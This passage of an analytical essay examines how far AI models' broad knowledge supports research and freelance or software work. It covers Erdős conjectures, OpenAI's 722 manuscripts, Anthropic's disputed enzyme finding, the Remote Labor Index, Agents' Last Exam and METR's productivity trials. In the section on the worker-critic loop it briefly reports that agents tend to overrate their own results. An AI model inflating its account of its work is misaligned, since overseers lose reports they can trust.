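Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five of the conjectures at least once, including the first on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18. This problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest member N can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Doubling from 1 gives half of 2ⁿ, and the best construction that people had found gives about 0.22 of it.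 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. However small a positive number ε one chooses, some sets satisfy

N ≤ ε · 2ⁿ

The proof uses linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices that can be used to construct the sets. While trying to understand it, Bloom reworked the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which he found more natural.

More attempts did not help with most of the problems. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, finding three distinct arguments for each. But 172 completed attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures produced nothing. In the formula for Gwern's loop, p was close to one for a couple of problems and too small to measure for most of the others, so an average cost per discovery is a poor guide to the cost of the next one.

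The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean is a large job in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The models had access to an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The library may not have mattered much, since access to it made no difference to accuracy in OEIS Open, a similar test on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. If this also holds for the Erdős problems, Astra relied mainly on what it had learned in training and on what it worked out during the attempt.

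Yet all five models had trained on a wide range of text and could consult the same papers, and four of them solved nothing, so breadth cannot explain why only Astra succeeded. Astra was probably better at using what it knew over many hours of work on one problem. Breadth may still be necessary for such proofs, but the test provides no evidence that it is enough.

### What OpenAI's manuscripts add

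By 29 October, the number of solved problems had risen to 17 of the 68, according to the test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that another unreleased model had produced and OpenAI had published on 6 October.

OpenAI claims that the manuscripts, which fall into 372 groups of related results, contain full or partial solutions to open problems across most of mathematics. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot. If each group answered one problem and every answer was correct, the success rate would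 be about 9%. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

Some of the results have since been checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also corrected 14 more, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries most about proofs without a Lean version. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the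 original problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about the August results.

Readability is a separate problem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Others were less critical, and one told reporters that the papers he looked at cited earlier work better. Clear writing matters for research across fields because it helps people reuse a method. Mathematicians were able to reuse the method of the unit-distance proof within days because they understood it, whereas a proof that nobody can follow would have shown them only whether the conjecture was true.

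### An enzyme in a database

Discoveries in biology are harder to judge because no program can verify them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

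Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a very large database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase sat beside a row of repeated DNA units. Each unit was about 200 letters long, and a gene for a protein of unknown function sat next to the row. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session transcripts show Claude found the family by looking directly at the DNA and recognising the repeats as atypical.

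Anthropic doesn't yet know what the system does, and outside scientists have called the work interesting but preliminary. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company also acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The company claims only that the repeats and the additional protein are new.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that claim. His group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude while using it for research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his account and Anthropic's denial. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* carried a report in which Mestre told CNN that his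 unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding".

The group's findings could have reached the agents in two ways. Anthropic could have trained a later model on Mestre's conversations, making the findings part of that model's static knowledge, or the agents could have received his notes during the search as supplied context. There is no public evidence of either, and two groups that look at the same viruses may well see the same repeats. The transcripts are good evidence that the agent examined the DNA, but they don't rule out that earlier training made it more likely to find this family interesting. Anthropic could test this by searching its training data for the conversations, or by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the conversations.

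Even if the discovery was fully independent, much of it came from supplied context. The repeats were in the database, and people had chosen both the database and the type of enzyme. Claude's static knowledge included what reverse transcriptases normally look like and why repeated DNA beside an enzyme gene might matter, but any specialist in these enzymes knows that too. Specialists lack the time to look at 200,000 genes, and Yoon and colleagues describe the shortage of expert attention as the bottleneck. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of tireless attention than for the value of knowing many fields. But it counts against Karpathy's worry, since Claude's knowledge of the usual pattern seems to have helped it notice an unusual one.

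### Choosing questions and judging results

Like a GDPval task, an Erdős problem has a statement that contains everything specific to the problem, so a solver needs no knowledge of a particular laboratory or colleague. Both also have a clear standard for judging whether an answer is right. Much research has neither feature.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work in AI. The agents did all the engineering on both, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with a different model ended in much the same way. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and the judges had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them strict. Still, models are trained on a great deal of writing about AI research, so a lack of general knowledge is unlikely to be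 the main reason for the failures. Such projects also require someone to decide whether an experiment answers the question, and no tool can check that decision the way Lean checks a proof.

Mathematicians ran a comparable test called First Proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe. The contributors supplied ten problems that they had solved in their own research but not published. Expert referees graded answers from four AI systems without knowing their source, and answers to seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also considered novelty and exposition, so the better results in mathematics don't depend entirely on automatic checking. They may be due more to someone having already stated the problem precisely.

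That first step can be the hardest. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. Models may be able to do some of this. Several mathematicians found questions in OpenAI's October collection so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model had posed them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

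Breadth has therefore contributed to original research, but mostly in solving precisely stated problems and searching existing papers and data. In mathematics, models have solved such problems, at least once by using ideas from a distant branch, and have found answers in neglected papers. The evidence from biology is limited to a search through existing data, with human scientists doing the laboratory work. There is no comparable evidence yet of a model choosing a research programme and carrying it through to results that specialists accept.

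Mathematicians have meanwhile found uses for the models as they are. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

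## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are self-contained, like Erdős problems and GDPval tasks. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in about 85% of GDPval comparisons, but on only 6.3% of these projects. It had the same weights in both tests, and so the same breadth of knowledge. The main difference was the kind of work, since many GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, while many of these projects end in an animation, a building plan or a 3D model.

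The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released the index in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects. Most are past jobs that the researchers bought from experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of a brief, any input files and the work that the professional delivered. That work took 28.9 hours and was priced at $633 on average, although half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

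The Remote Labor Index takes its projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out physical work, teamwork, jobs that require talking to the client and jobs whose results take months to judge. It also leaves out content writing, because models could already do much of it, and most legal work, because of concerns about personal information. Some of these exclusions make the test harder for AI than freelance work in general and others make it easier, so a score of 15% doesn't mean that AI can do 15% of remote work.

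For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's result with the freelancer's. They judge whether the AI's result satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which result is the freelancer's. Nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would meet the standard set by the first, so a competent person new to the project might score well below 100%.

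Evaluators in the original study agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because almost all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more informative. They reviewed every success, and when they judged one AI result from each of 50 random projects, they found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

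### A ring and a bathroom

In one project, a client wants to see how an engagement ring would look with a marquise, a long stone with pointed ends, instead of its rectangular emerald-cut stone. The freelancer receives a photograph of the ring and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows the attempts of three models from 2026. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but up close its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded and looked unprofessional.

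Another client wants to redesign a bathroom and supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The job is to draw a clean plan with dimensions, suggest furniture layouts and produce realistic images of the new room. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures. A generated picture may not match the room's measurements, so the client couldn't use it to check whether the new bathroom would fit. Fable 5 produced the best plan and model of the three, but the Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted its work on either project.

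Neither failure seems to come from a lack of local knowledge. The client's wishes were in the brief, and a jeweller who had never met the client could have seen that the prongs were wrong.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best system in October 2025 was Manus, an AI agent that completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. On the test's leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, scores rose slowly at first, to 3.75% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.17% for Opus 4.6, and then much faster.

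| Reported | Model | Automation rate | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $30 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | not reported |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | not reported |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | not reported |
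| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | not reported |

Some accounts give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. Fable 5 succeeded on 35 of those 218, so its score would have been 14.6% if it had failed all the missing projects. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, which suggests that the evaluators eventually got results for the other 22 projects and accepted three of them.

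The November scores come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a report on the leaderboard by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. It quotes the Center for AI Safety as saying that the score doubles every three months. This fits the record, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, in a little over a year. The pace can't last, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

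The test setup improved along with the models. In 2025 attempts were typically short and cost $2.34 on average, and the researchers' own computer-use software ended a session after an hour by default. By July 2026 each model had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, such as Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. Each model ran in the software its developer sells for such work, Claude Code or Codex.

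The Center for AI Safety also added a worker-critic loop. One agent does the work, and another opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. Agents tend to overrate their own results, and the Center reports that the loop improved those results, though it doesn't say by how much. The critic adds no information about the client, so the loop is consistent with the claim that static knowledge is enough. It helps a model apply knowledge it already has, as the instructions to inspect its own files did for GPT-5 on GDPval.

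Running an old model in the new set-up would be the cleanest way to separate the two causes, but the Center published no such run. The July scores still allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% with the new set-up. If the systems of 2025 would have done no better under the same conditions, the new set-up alone would have raised the old record by at most 3.8 points. The other 9.5 points of the 13.3-point rise are the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, which both had the new tools and the critic.

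Part of that gap may be due to budget, since Fable 5 had three times as much to spend. The Center gave it more because it costs more per token, and chose both limits so that most projects would finish within them. A better model may also benefit more from a critic, in which case some of the gain couldn't be credited to either alone. Still, the models probably account for most of the rise to July. The later jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to attribute. Welingelichte Kringen reports the same 24-hour limit and a budget for each project, but doesn't report whether the budget or the tools had changed.

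The newest score also depends more on careful judging. Evaluators in the original study took 11 minutes per comparison on average, which was enough because the mistakes were often glaring. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to need more time, and perhaps agree less, as the work improved. Smaller mistakes, such as slightly wrong prongs on a ring, take longer to find.

### Why most projects fail

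The researchers read the evaluators' comments on roughly 400 results from 2025 and sorted the problems into overlapping categories. About 46% of the results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% had parts that were inconsistent with each other. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of the required eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next.

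Knowing the client better would have prevented few of these failures. For example, an agent doesn't need to talk to the client to know that a house should look the same from both sides. The freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief and files, and the researchers asked for anything missing. In the break-even rule, e, the gain from experience in one particular job, is therefore small here. Some local knowledge may still have been missing, because the freelancer could have exchanged messages with the client that never reached the brief, and the agents were told not to ask questions.

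A lack of depth explains more of the failures, especially in visual work and the use of specialist software. Mazeika and colleagues observed that agents often couldn't check their own work when that required looking at it closely or interacting with it, as in architecture and game development. The successes in 2025 were mostly sound editing, logos and other images, reports, and code for interactive charts. A model can produce all of these by writing text or calling a tool that generates the image or sound. A building plan requires many small decisions that have to fit together in space, and the agent has to notice when they don't.

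The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, and found that the success rates of the July models stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models failed at some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. On GDPval, by contrast, the models of 2025 did worse as tasks got longer.

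This result bears on the dispute about learning. A person learns a lot about a project over 100 hours, so if models failed mainly because they can't learn while they work, they would probably do worst on the longest projects. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes and Fable 5 had 38, and once these are spread over several groups, only a steep decline would be visible. A context window can also support learning within a project, and the index contains no second job for the same client, where a freelancer would start with an advantage.

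AI judges also have difficulty with visual work. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens both results in real applications, and adjusted its threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as people had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than double the 6.3% and 8.3% that human evaluators accepted. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its shape, and a judge that handles the software badly won't do that. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI judges may therefore be adequate for comparing models with each other while exaggerating how close the models are to people.

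### Agents' Last Exam

Another test suggests that the lack of depth isn't limited to design work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work, from manufacturing to law. Most began as projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. A typical video task is to move a running cheetah into footage of a different race, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out of each frame and matching the colours.

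Programs do most of the scoring by comparing the result with the expert's or checking it against fixed criteria. Many tasks have a condition that the result must meet to score at all. For example, instructions for a machine tool score zero if the tool would collide with something, even if the finished surface would be smooth. A pass requires full marks, which is stricter than a reasonable client would be. Sun and colleagues don't report how often a second expert would pass.

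The headline pass rate, below 1%, is an average across strong and weak systems on only the hardest tasks. The published results from June 2026 cover three slightly overlapping sets of public tasks.

| Task set | Tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term: partly within reach of current agents | 67 | 38.1% | 34.3% |
| Full-Spectrum: at least one task from each field | 55 | 22.7% | 20.9% |
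| Last-Exam: the hardest tasks | 38 | 0% | 0% |
| All distinct tasks | 152 | 24.0% | 22.0% |

The Full-Spectrum set is the most relevant to Amodei's claim, because the researchers chose it for coverage and the other two for difficulty. Each model passed about a fifth of its tasks. Sun and colleagues plan to replace public tasks regularly, so later scores may be for different tasks. These results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

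Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but slightly lower on Agents' Last Exam. The gap of two percentage points on Agents' Last Exam was about three tasks, so the models were effectively level. The two tests differ in scoring and time limits, and Agents' Last Exam stopped runs after five hours. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that Fable 5's lead on freelance projects reflects a general lead in professional depth.

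Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model accounts for about three times as much of the spread in pass rates as the software around it. With the same software, pass rates ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five agent programs. This supports the view that better models caused most of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, although none of these programs was as limited as some of the 2025 set-ups.

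Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one system, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about three quarters of cases, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, and they conclude that the main bottleneck is a lack of domain knowledge. That would be a problem for Amodei's view, since broad training should provide such knowledge.

The agents often wrote an improvised script when an expert would have opened the trade's usual software. A model might do this because it doesn't know how the trade works, or because it has practised writing code far more than using graphical programs. Either would count as a wrong approach. Average scores, which give partial credit, ranged from about 55% to 85% in computational mathematics but were below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues partly favour the second explanation, suggesting that developers train models on many more tasks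 in fields close to programming.

### Training each skill in beforehand

If models lack practice, developers could supply more of it before release. In May 2025 Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, argued on Patel's podcast that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work given enough data on each task. On this view a model doesn't need to learn on the job, because its developer can train it in jewellery design and architecture in advance. Patel answered in December 2025 that the need to build in each skill shows how poorly models generalise. A person who has learned one drawing program can usually use another without special training.

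The rise in scores is good evidence that models can gain depth without learning on the job. Each model on the leaderboard had fixed weights, and none had worked for these clients before. The researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, so developers are unlikely to have trained models on the answers. But developers could have trained them on thousands of similar projects, as Douglas and Bricken recommend.

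Their full claim is harder to confirm because it concerns existing algorithms, and the scores don't show whether Anthropic raised its score from 17.9% to 41.3% with more data, a larger model or a new method. The best model still fails at most of the projects. Because the sample leaves out teamwork and contact with clients, even a score of 100% would not show that AI could automate white-collar work in general.

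If Patel is right that models generalise poorly, training on one kind of work should improve that kind and do little for others, so progress should come in sudden jumps on small groups of tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at the research group MIT FutureTech, looked for this pattern in more than 17,000 evaluations in which workers judged how well AI did text-based tasks from their own jobs. The evaluations covered more than 3,000 tasks and showed little evidence of such jumps, which counts against Patel. But training on hundreds of occupations at once would also produce a broad, gradual rise, and models have had more training on text than on anything else.

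Other comparisons are more favourable to him. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, tested models on GDPval's public tasks and on an extended set of its own. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 85.6% on the public tasks to 62.9% on the extended set, while Fable 5's fell only from 78.6% to 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why Opus 5's score fell so much more than Fable 5's. Opus 5 may have been trained more on material like the public tasks.

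Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. The same models completed about a fifth of the freelance projects, but the figures aren't comparable, because Epoch AI gives partial credit and the index doesn't. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the one that completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

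Poor generalisation from freelance work to office work could explain that result. Missing local knowledge could also explain it, because Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather the context that a freelance brief would supply. To test generalisation separately, researchers could train two copies of a model on professional projects, leaving jewellery and architecture out of one copy's training, and then compare both copies on jewellery and architecture projects. If the copy trained without them improved nearly as much as the other, developers would not need to build in each skill separately.

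Even if Patel is right about generalisation, training a model in each skill may still be worthwhile when many people need that skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $1 million to train a model to use a jewellery design program well. Every copy of the model then has the skill, so with 100,000 users the cost is $10 each. Human jewellers each have to learn the program individually. This advantage of fixed weights can offset a lot of inefficient learning, but it disappears when only one customer needs the skill. To learn one jeweller's preferences for prongs, a model would need a method that costs far less than $1 million, and she would have to supply the examples.

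## Software repositories: newcomers against maintainers

A programmer who joins an existing project has to work with years of other people's decisions, whereas a freelancer in the Remote Labor Index starts from a client's brief. The project's repository holds the code and a record of every change to it, but not always the reasons for those changes. Its maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, know many of the reasons, while a newcomer has to work them out. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has timed maintainers and newcomers on the same tasks, but only a handful.

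### Five issues from METR's own code

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses five issues, or requests to fix or add something, from one of METR's internal repositories. One issue contained two unrelated requests, so there were six tasks, all real work for METR's staff. Outside contractors and three models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) also attempted the tasks. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's, from 0 for a change that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept as it was. Contractors' times are available for four of the tasks.

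| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a charting step that stops with an error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Change how a statistical method weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the double issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

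The whole request for the second task was a short title and the sentence "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A maintainer knows which program this is about and which weights the team wants, while a contractor has to find the program first.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Adding the comments took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed to do it properly in all of about 30 attempts. On METR's other tasks, o1 succeeded about half the time when a task took people 39 minutes, so a five-minute task should have been easy for it. Failure is less surprising if the task counts as 93 minutes long.

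Under the break-even rule, 1 + e is between about 5 and 18 here, so a model given the same repository would have to be about 5 to 18 times as productive as a contractor to match a maintainer. The range comes from four pairs of times in one repository, and three of the four tasks were five-minute jobs. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task, and two of the solutions did not get full marks. Kwa and colleagues describe the models' success rates as "reasonably consistent" with those predicted from the contractors' times, but six tasks are too few to test the match closely.

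The extra time also varied less than the ratios. Contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers, whether the task took the maintainer 5 minutes or 20. This would make sense if contractors spent most of the extra time learning how the project works. An 80-minute delay is much longer than a five-minute job itself, but it would add only about a third to the longest of the six tasks, which took a maintainer nearly four hours.

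SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of issues from public repositories, shows a similar pattern. Its annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four issues estimated at under 15 minutes. They took two to three hours on two issues estimated at one to four hours. So a newcomer's disadvantage may shrink as tasks get longer, unless the longer tasks also require more local knowledge.

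Gaps in general technical knowledge caused some of the contractors' delay. They often didn't know the tools and techniques in the code, such as DVC, a program for managing data, or had forgotten how bootstrapping works. The models consistently knew such things but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. Their broad knowledge spared them some of the learning the contractors had to do, but did not bring them close to the maintainers.

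### What a time horizon measures

The contractor experiment was a check on METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, they paid skilled people to do the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a curve:

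p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025.

The people whose times supply t are new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in that time. Someone who already knew the project might need much less. METR cautions that a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced professional does in an eight-hour day. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, which makes them fair to outsiders but unlike much of a maintainer's work.

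Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model that succeeded as often as a contractor could therefore make up some of a maintainer's lead by working faster. But speed doesn't help with a task the model keeps getting wrong, such as the comments in ten files.

A model is also not reliable at every task shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. By the same method, METR's contractors had a horizon of only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, because the pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early. A longer horizon than the contractors' is therefore weak evidence that a model is the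 better worker.

Very long horizons would be more relevant to the dispute about learning, since a long task leaves time to learn how the project works. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as the target for their forecasts partly because new employees begin to finish their onboarding after about that long, so a system that could complete such tasks might be able to acquire context as an employee does. METR's current tasks are too short to test this, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

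### Maintainers with and without AI

METR also tested whether AI helped maintainers in repositories they knew well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average. The repositories were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average. Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve, mostly jobs of two hours or less, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

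The trial covered 246 issues and measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A statistical adjustment allowed for differences in difficulty between the two groups of issues. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. It actually increased their time by 19% (S = +19%), so work that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time.

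Local knowledge seems to have been part of the reason AI slowed developers down. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best and on those for which they needed little reference material. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it made changes in the wrong place. Another described a line that had to stay because, in an odd case of backwards compatibility, older data or programs still relied on it. The model didn't have this information, and the developer found such things very hard to explain to it.

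AI was more useful where the maintainers were newcomers themselves. A developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, estimated the job would have taken three more hours without AI. In another case, Cursor found a testing function the developer hadn't known was in the project.

Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they examined 21 possible causes with too little data to test each one properly. They found evidence for five, including the developers' overconfidence in AI. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who could tell when it would waste time would have worked without it and been no slower. The trial compares maintainers who use AI with maintainers who don't, so it doesn't directly test whether AI could do the work better alone.

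These results are now mostly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in working time, so AI could have slowed either group slightly.

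METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of surveyed developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers more selective too. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20% using deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers.

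Developers report much larger gains. In a May 2026 METR survey, 349 technical workers said that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*. The developers in the first trial were also sure that AI had helped them, so these estimates may be too high. Still, the maintainers' attitude has changed. If they turn down paid work because they would have to do it without AI, they probably find AI useful.

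### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Automated tests can show whether new code works, but maintainers ask for more before they merge it into the project's official version. In METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two of the repositories in the first trial. One was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The agent did not see the tests that the maintainers had written for each issue, and its code passed them 38% of the time.

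METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work each, about a third of the roughly 1.3 hours the original maintainers had taken per issue.

The reviewers' reasons fall roughly into local conventions, which depend on the project's standards, and plain errors, which would be wrong in any project.

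| Problem | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% | Plain error |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% | Mostly local convention |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% | Mostly local convention |
| Wrong formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% | Local convention |
| Other faults, such as long-winded or fragile code | 64% | 50% | Some of each |

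In the attempts that passed the tests, most of the problems concerned local conventions that the agent could have read but failed to follow. Both projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public, and METR checked that none of the issues required private knowledge. The agent could, for example, have copied the way neighbouring files were documented. METR suspects that better instructions and examples would have helped.

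A human newcomer might break the same rules in a first contribution, but most would remember them after a reviewer pointed this out. A model with fixed weights makes the same mistake in the next session unless someone adds the rule to its instructions or it learns to look for such rules on its own. The 26 minutes may therefore be needed only a few times for a human newcomer but on every task for a model.

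In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR scored the models relative to this rate, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests.

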